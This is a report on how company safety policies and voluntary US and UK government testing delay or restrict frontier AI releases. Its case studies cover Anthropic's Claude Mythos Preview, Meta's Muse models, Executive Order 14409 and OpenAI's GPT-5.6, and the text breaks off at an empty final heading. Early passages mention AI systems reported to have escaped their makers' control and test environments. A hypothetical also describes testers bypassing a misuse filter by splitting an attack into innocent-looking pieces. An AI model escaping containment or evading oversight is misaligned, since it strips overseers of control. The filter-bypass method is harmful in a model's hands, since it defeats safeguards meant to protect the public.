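# Company safety processes and voluntary government testing as brakes on the release of frontier AI models

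## Who can stop an AI model's release, and by what power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the few companies that build them. Before releasing a new model to the public, a company has its own staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. In the United States and Britain, government specialists may also test the model if the company agrees. Neither country requires the company to get a licence before release.

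By the autumn of 2026 this arrangement was in dispute. In September, after reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor them, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news report of November 2026. Whether companies can do without outside oversight depends a good deal on what has slowed or stopped their releases. Finding that out requires knowing who could stop a given model, when, and with what authority.

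### From training to public release

A company first trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that gradually adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. During training, usually only the company can step in, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

Employees often start using a model before its training has ended, increasingly as an agent, meaning a system that carries out many steps by itself, such as writing code and then running it. The model can already do damage at this stage, before any customer has seen it. Several companies said in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments. In October, CAISI (the US government's testing centre for AI models), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling such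 incidents. The agencies advise companies to start or resume a training run, an evaluation or a deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA, a news site. Under this advice, a model could be stopped well before release, and the decision would rest with the company's own executives.

A company tests a model while also using it internally. Its safety staff do most of the testing, though it may also bring in private evaluation firms and governments. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its evaluators test models before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards limit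 misuse through refusals, filters on requests and restricted access. If a model only refuses testers' requests, they learn little about what it could do for someone who gets around those refusals.

Release begins when people outside the company can use the model rather than only test it. A company may offer the model to everyone at once, or it may start with selected partners, such as a few banks and security firms that want to find flaws in their own software, and widen access later. Partners can report faults or decline to use the model, but they have no say over whether the public gets it. Some models may never be released beyond the partners. After a public release, a company that has kept the weights to itself can still monitor how people use the model and tighten its safeguards or withdraw it.

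### What a company can take back

Users reach a closed model only through its developer's or a partner's servers. The developer can therefore add a filter overnight, remove a feature, cut off a customer, or end a mistaken release by switching the model off. It cannot recover what the model has already produced, so a user who obtained a working attack program would still have it.

With an open-weight model the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. From then on there are copies on machines the developer knows nothing about. It can delete its own download page, which does nothing about the people who already have the file. Safeguards are equally hard to preserve, since anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals and can run it without the filters the company had placed around it. The last chance to stop an open-weight release comes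 before publication. (A developer can soften this by offering the model through its own servers for some months and publishing the weights only afterwards.)

Government testers can examine openly released weights without anyone's permission. A British minister told Parliament in February 2025 that the UK's institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. An assessment of published weights can warn users and other governments, but it comes too late to prevent the release.

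### What counts as a brake

A brake is a decision or rule that delays, narrows, changes or prevents a release that would otherwise have gone ahead. Identifying one means comparing what happened with what would have happened without that decision or rule.

Suppose a company plans to release a model in October, but its testers find in September that the model would help users attack hospital networks. If the company delays the release until December so its engineers can build a filter, that decision is a brake. It would also be a brake if the company kept the October date but, because of the finding, dropped a feature or limited access to a hundred customers. A delay would not be a brake if the company lacked the computing power to serve its customers until December or was waiting for a rival's launch to pass, even if it publicly attributed the delay to caution.

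Delays with two causes are harder to judge. If the filter took until mid-November and the computing power until December, the release would have come in December anyway, so the safety decision changed what was released but did not delay it. Companies have an interest in describing such a delay as prudence, and they hold most of the evidence. Outsiders have to infer the cause from clues such as a previously announced launch date, a test result that preceded the change of plan, or a release that resumed once engineers had fixed the fault. Similarly, a pause in training is a brake only if it made some release later, smaller or different.

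Counting visible delays and disputes will also understate the influence of rules that work well. A company that expects strict testers may build stronger safeguards from the start and then pass without incident. It is hard to see how an outsider could measure this influence, since a model could also pass smoothly if testing had no effect on it.

### How a safety framework works

Any internal brake on a company's release of a model usually works through the company's safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same general procedure.

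The company begins by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives a person with basic scientific training real help in developing a biological weapon. Setting thresholds in advance matters because a company with a finished model and a rival about to launch will be strongly tempted to judge the risk acceptable.

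Testing comes next, and usually starts with what the model can do when its safeguards are off. Under President Biden, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) similarly defined a model with dangerous abilities as a "dual-use foundation model" even if its developer had added safeguards for end users. A common measure is uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can achieve. Testers might ask two groups of volunteers to attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one, and give the model to only one group. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. Whether that crosses the company's threshold depends on judgement and on how the company worded the threshold.

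Even the methods for evaluating AI models are unsettled. The US government released an initial draft of its own guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment only on 24 November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the federal term for AI.) Agents are even harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told AP that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a huge mistake it made in the process.

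If the model crosses a threshold, or the tests cannot rule out that it has, the company adds safeguards and has people try to defeat them. The decision on release, based on the results, may rest with the chief executive, a committee of senior staff or the board. A model that crosses a threshold may still be released with more safeguards or to fewer people.

The obvious weakness of a company's own safety process is that the same company sets the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the safeguards and decides whether to release the model, and can also rewrite the framework. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) observed that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results of companies' internal tests. But a company knows its model better than anyone else and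 can act on a finding the same day, which an outside tester with three weeks' access cannot match. The outside tester can offer a judgement from someone who does not profit from the launch.

### The two government testers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed NIST, part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing powerful models, and his administration set up the institute within NIST. Around the same time, leading companies were making voluntary safety commitments to the White House. President Trump revoked the order after returning to office in January 2025; the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says he "immediately" eliminated the Biden administration's AI policies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the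 institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, a date inferred from *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a post by the advocacy group ARI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made the centre industry's main point of contact for testing and gave it the job of reaching voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. In September 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By 12 October news reports were calling the centre CAISSI, the name used on its own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The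 tasks on that page are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" for "AI", so the centre gained no new power over releases. It also has a role in the voluntary testing that grew out of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

UK AISI, the British counterpart, began in April 2023 as a government team called the Foundation Model Taskforce and later became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, in the announcement *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By its third progress report, the institute had begun testing advanced systems before their deployment. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash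 growth and deliver Plan for Change* directed its work towards weapons, cyber-attacks and crime and away from bias and freedom of speech, though Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that its work would not change. Nothing in the announcement changed the limits on the institute's authority. The government had said in 2023 that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as "safe" and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

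CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, AP reported. In April 2026 it hired a director who was gone within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move there. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre money and prominence. The lack of published research may matter more than either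 effect, because testers with no power to give orders depend on somebody hearing what they found. If they publish nothing, the company under test may be the only audience outside government.

### Four powers and one invented model

"Oversight" can mean four different powers. The power to know is access to the model or its test results, either by the company's permission or by legal right. The power to advise is the ability to present findings to whoever makes the release decision. The power to decide is control over whether the model is released and in what form. The power to compel is the ability to force an unwilling company to comply, through an order backed by legal penalties.

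A hypothetical company, Alder, has a model called Heron. In March, Alder's safety staff discover that Heron, without safeguards, can break into well-defended networks, which crosses a threshold in Alder's framework. They recommend that only vetted security firms get access, but the chief executive makes the decision. She accepts the recommendation for the spring, then sets a public launch for 1 June with a filter on dangerous requests.

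Alder gives CAISI and UK AISI access to Heron for three weeks in May, and decides what their testers can see. The testers find that a user can bypass the filter by splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces, and they advise Alder to fix it. The chief executive moves the launch from 1 June to 20 June. Testing acted as a brake because the institutes found a flaw that Alder would have missed and the chief executive chose to act on it. Neither institute could have stopped her from keeping the original date. An external auditor, which checks whether a company's safety controls exist and work, could not have stopped her either if it worked under a voluntary contract. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but AP pointed out that their companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations.

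A government official could use export-control law, as the US government did in 2026 against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, to forbid Alder from supplying Heron abroad. Alder would have to comply or fight the order in court, even though the official may never have seen a test of Heron. The people with the power to compel a company may not understand its model, and in this example Alder's own safety staff, who understand Heron best, can only advise.

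Two changes to the story would alter the verdict. If Alder's servers could not have handled public use before 20 June, the testers' finding caused no delay, though the repaired filter still counts as a change to the release. If Alder had published Heron's weights on 1 June, every copy would have kept working even if the chief executive regretted the release the next day and the official issued an order the day after that.

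## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, it gave access to about fifty organisations on condition that they use the model for cybersecurity. There is more public evidence about this decision than about most other cases of a company withholding its own model.

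### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's employees were using the model well before the public heard of it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review before allowing wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's systems. It had never held such a review before. The first version passed and went into internal use on 24 February. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

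The public announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives examples of the flaws the model found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these before the announcement. Anthropic claimed the model had found thousands of other serious flaws, many of which it would not describe until they were fixed.

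DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark for cybersecurity skills, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best. Anthropic gave the zero-day findings as its reason for withholding the model, and the benchmark gap alone might not have stopped a release.

### Who decided and who got access

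In the system card, Anthropic wrote "we decided" without naming who made the decision. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives final authority over risk assessments and the resulting release plans to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, so both probably took part. UK AISI tested the model and Anthropic discussed its abilities with US officials, but the company presented the decision as its own, and the US government responded later.

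The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and they agreed to share what they learned where they could. On Amazon's cloud service, only organisations on an initial allow-list could use the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

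Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

### A decision outside the safety framework

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that the restriction did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3.0 of the policy had taken effect on 24 February, the day the model went into internal use. It has four capability thresholds, none of which covers cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. The third covers AI systems with the opportunity to sabotage important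 work, and the fourth covers those that could dramatically speed up research, including research on AI.

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against all four and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It believed the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone had access to the model. It acknowledged that the judgement was getting harder, because many of the tests with clear scores had become too easy for the model and staff had to rely on trends and colleagues' impressions. The policy as written would apparently still have let Anthropic sell the model to the public, with filters on chemical and biological requests.

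The RSP arguably failed to catch the first model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell. Anthropic could reply that the RSP covers only the worst outcomes, which it describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves lesser dangers to ordinary judgement. That is a fair account of the text. But *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's post of 2 June, estimates that a major attack on most of the partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. It is not obvious why a danger on that scale needs no threshold.

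The restriction did not breach the policy either. In notes on version 3.1, which took effect five days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) stated explicitly that it could still take measures such as pausing development even where the RSP did not require them. The company has not since turned the Mythos decision into a rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, kept the same four areas of risk but revised their definitions.

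### What happened to the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Under the early versions, if a model crossed a capability threshold, the company could not continue training or deploying it until it had matching safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

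The promise had always included an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was looser and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers nevertheless took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

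Version 3.0 removed the pledge. Anthropic still commits to its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. It turned more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced the pledge with a published list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company explains why it thinks it is justified in continuing.

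Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests had often been too ambiguous to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might be unable to build the strictest safeguards.

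Anthropic's decision whether to delay now depends partly on what its rivals do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a rival merely adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay. If the argument that everyone else is taking the same risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to appoint directors, must both approve.

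A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not meet this standard, so the promises to delay did not apply to it.

### The objections, and what Mythos adds to them

Williams and Freund wrote before the Mythos announcement, and their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative. They argued that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would hurt its reputation less. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that finds the risk too high but justifies release anyway will not have the same effect. They worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken theirs too. Anthropic still sets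 its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

They still ended up mildly in favour of the change. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Requiring a company to stop at a threshold also gives it a reason not to recognise that it has reached one.

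Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the pledge probably would not have covered. The old policy had no formal threshold for cyber operations and only listed them as an ability under "active assessment". Version 3.0 removed that reference. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic may have come to think that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

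Limiting access to Mythos Preview is fairly consistent with the argument that a careful company should not stop alone, because it did not slow Anthropic's research. Its staff kept using the model and working on the next ones. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but even a short head start helps defenders, since a flaw repaired in May stays repaired when a rival's model arrives in December. Withholding a product on these terms is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, and it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would halt development if its own test results warranted it.

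### Computing power, price and publicity

Anthropic may simply have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The high price of Mythos Preview is consistent with this, since it may reflect how expensive the model is to run. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, the price was two and a half times what Anthropic charged in June for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, which was $10 and $50 per million tokens.

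A shortage of computing power could explain why Anthropic served fewer customers, but not why it told them to use the model only for cybersecurity, or why it gave away $100 million of usage, enough for about 800 billion tokens of output at the listed price. The June releases are stronger evidence against this explanation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, and the two are the same model with different safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5, which has more safeguards, to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. If computing power had been the obstacle, it should have held back Fable 5 as well.

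This does not settle what happened in April, when Anthropic may have had less capacity or a more expensive model. A general release might have been delayed anyway, but the safety decision would still have determined who had the model in the meantime and what they could do with it.

The idea that Anthropic was reserving the model for customers willing to pay more is weaker. It could have done that by charging everyone the high price, but it turned away paying customers and gave its partners the first months of use free.

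Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell is a good way to advertise it, and Anthropic benefits from its reputation as the careful company. OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 when it at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator that turned out to be harmless. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the two cases and argues that the parallel fails because OpenAI acted on a general worry, while Anthropic worried specifically that releasing Mythos would let anyone with a credit card obtain attacks on essentially all the world's software.

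That may be an overstatement, but the evidence of danger does not come from Anthropic alone. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux fixed real flaws. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a text, for many of the flaws that had not been fixed. Once it releases the details, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that Anthropic had those details in April. By June, by Anthropic's count, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

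Anthropic may have enjoyed the attention and still have been right about the danger. Its usual practice is better evidence than its motives of whether the decision acted as a brake. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without making that model generally available, so it would otherwise probably have released this one too.

### How Anthropic eased the restriction

Withholding the model from attackers also kept it from most of the people who defend software. The first partners were mostly large American companies. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools eventually. In the same post, it said general access would require "highly robust" safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge,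 any other developer had yet built.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Anthropic can hardly have solved the problem in the seven days between the two dates, so Fable 5's safeguards must have been nearly ready when it wrote that post. It seems to have settled for cruder safeguards than the ones it had described. Anthropic had said the difficulty was blocking attackers precisely enough that defenders could keep working. According to Constellation Research, Fable 5 passes questions on sensitive cybersecurity topics to Opus 4.8, an older model at half the price, so both attackers and defenders lose the stronger model's help on those topics.

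If the method works, it is a sensible trade-off, and most people who use Fable 5 for other things will never notice it. But filters of this kind do catch innocent requests. Anthropic later revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to produce substantially fewer false alarms, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, its product page for the series. Outsiders could not easily judge whether the cyber safeguards met the condition of 2 June, because "highly robust" is not a pass-or-fail test.

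The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class and then got it with some of its abilities blocked. A US export-control order soon took Fable 5 offline for a time. The less restricted line is still not on general sale. Anthropic notes on that line's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that access to Mythos 5.1 remains limited to a small set of vetted organisations. In October Anthropic expanded a programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer filters on their requests.

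### Meta's claim to have done the same

In September 2026 Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that he was suggesting the industry did not need a general slowdown. The example served his argument that companies could already hold themselves back.

Much less can be checked in Meta's case. Meta unveiled Muse Spark, the first Muse model, on 8 April (Fortune, 2026). The Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta face first tough test after layoffs*, which relied on a Reuters report with unnamed sources, says that Meta then delayed the interface for outside developers to build on the model several times, and that it still had no launch date on 3 June. A safety problem could cause such a delay, but so could unfinished software or a shortage of computing power.

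Meta also declined to publish Muse Spark's weights, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. A safety motive is plausible, since nobody can recall published weights, but so is a commercial one, since rivals could use them. By August Meta was promising to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. If the danger was real in April, Meta must have repaired the model, held back the dangerous parts or changed its mind about the risk, and an outsider would need to know which.

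It is unclear whether Zuckerberg was referring to either of these episodes or to a delay that never became public. Outsiders can check Anthropic's account against repaired software, named partners and dated documents. They can also confirm that Meta released some things late or kept them closed, but they cannot verify the reason Meta gives.

In August, Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases meet them, Axios reported. A published review with dates and test results would make the next such claim much easier to check. But the board might review a model only after its release.

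## The White House's voluntary testing of closed models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Until then his administration had mostly left the AI companies alone, but the cyber abilities of models like Mythos had alarmed officials. The order invited companies to let the government test such models before others got access to them. Companies may decline, and the scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models. The government did delay one major launch that summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but before the scheme was ready.

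### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order gave officials 60 days to design the scheme. It put the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security in charge. The Department of War acts here through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

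Their first task was to create a classified benchmark to test models' cyber abilities and set a threshold score. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualifies without learning how it scored.

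A developer can ask for this decision while it is building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and theft by insiders. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such models. The arrangement looks much like Project Glasswing, except that Anthropic presented the choice of partners there as its own.

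The threshold determines which models the scheme covers but does not restrict their release. The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The government can therefore learn about a model if the company agrees, and it can give advice. It also gets a say in who the first users are.

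Section 3(c) restrains officials less than it may seem to. It means only that section 3 of the order does not create a licensing power, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those laws later in June to issue an export-control order against Claude Fable 5.

### The thirty-day window

The order's 30-day period ends on the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, wrongly describe it as the 30 days before public release. A Reuters report republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model* describes the period correctly.

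Suppose a company wants to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October. Under the order, government testers could have the model from 2 August, 30 days before the banks and 60 days before the public launch. Under the common misreading, they would get it on 1 September, the same day as the banks. The order is somewhat more demanding of companies that release in stages than many reports suggest. If a company releases a model straight to the public, the order does not specify when the 30 days should start.

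Either way, 30 days is a maximum. Under the text, a company could provide its model for only two days and still say that it took part.

An earlier draft asked for more, according to Axios' *Scoop*, a May article based on a written summary that a second unnamed source confirmed. Companies would have shared their models, also voluntarily, at least 90 days before public release and would have given certain infrastructure providers access. Trump then called off a planned signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published on 10 September.

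The draft order set a minimum review of 90 days, while the final order sets a maximum of 30, and the two periods end at different events. Saying that the final order cut the review by two-thirds would therefore be inaccurate. With 90 days, testers could find a flaw, wait for the company to repair it and test the model again before the public launch. Thirty days might be enough for that if the repair is simple and the company submits a nearly finished model.

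### CAISI's agreements and the halt to its reports

When Trump signed the order, CAISI was already testing models, and five of the leading developers had agreed to some form of government testing. In May, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the renegotiated agreements reflect the Commerce secretary's instructions to the centre and Trump's AI action plan.

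The announcement came a day after press reports that the White House was considering a clearance system for new models. Section 3 does not mention CAISI, though its agreements and experience might have made it a natural choice for the main role in such a system. The section requires the officials in charge only to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

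About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause publication of its AI model evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The account rests on unnamed sources, who said the pause would last while the government put the order into effect. They linked the pause to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

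The White House declared its testing framework complete at the beginning of August, yet in November AP found that the centre still was not publishing its research. Officials could say that they are still putting the order into effect, since they continue to discuss it with companies. But a pause with no end date is hard to tell from a ban. (CAISI did put its name to October's advice on AI incidents, but that was general guidance for companies, not a report on how a particular model had performed.)

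### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios cited one unnamed source and said this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

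OpenAI confirmed the central claim a day later in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It wrote that it had shown the government the models' capabilities and its plans for them, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request." The series consisted of Sol, the most capable model, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

About 20 companies took part in the preview. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which sounds like a notification. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and Fortune (2026) reported that customers needed clearance before they could use the model. According to the most detailed description, from Wired by way of The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on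 it. The criteria officials used were unclear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, says the approval was given under the executive order, but the order's framework did not exist yet.

CAISI ran additional tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had agreed to a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

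The government's request was probably a brake on the release of GPT-5.6. It limited who could use the model at first, and the public launch came two days after the reported clearance. OpenAI agreed to the process but objected to it in the same post, saying that such restrictions keep "the best tools" from users and should not become the long-term default. OpenAI would have had little cause to complain if it had wanted the delay for its own reasons. Its safety framework also did not obviously require such a restriction. OpenAI had judged that Sol did not reach the framework's critical threshold for cyber abilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

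OpenAI might, however, have released Sol in stages even if nobody had asked. Its post says that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model, and gives that uncertainty, along with the jump in Sol's abilities, as a reason for a "phased release". OpenAI also meant to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. But without a request, it is unlikely that OpenAI would have sent its customer list to the US government, and the stages might have been shorter.

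White House officials asked for the restriction before CAISI ran its additional tests, so the tests did not start the delay. The officials cited security concerns and were still working out how to evaluate models at the time. The tests seem to have helped end the restriction, and they may also have improved the product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His remarks do not show whether the changes were to the model, its filters or the release plan.

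OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but refusing was clearly risky because the government had forced Anthropic to suspend access to its best models that same month. OpenAI called its agreement "the strongest path to broader availability", which reads more like calculation than enthusiasm. Reporters covering the July decision wrote of "permission" and "approval", and a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have found it hard to tell this process from a licence.

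It is also unclear why officials picked this model. On 22 June, days before the request became public, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, slightly more than Mythos Preview. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5-Cyber met far less political resistance than Anthropic's models had. The update was part of OpenAI's work with security companies and researchers, and officials may have worried less about those users than about the general public. That distinction would be sensible, but the government had published no criteria to show whether officials made it.

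### What is known of the August framework

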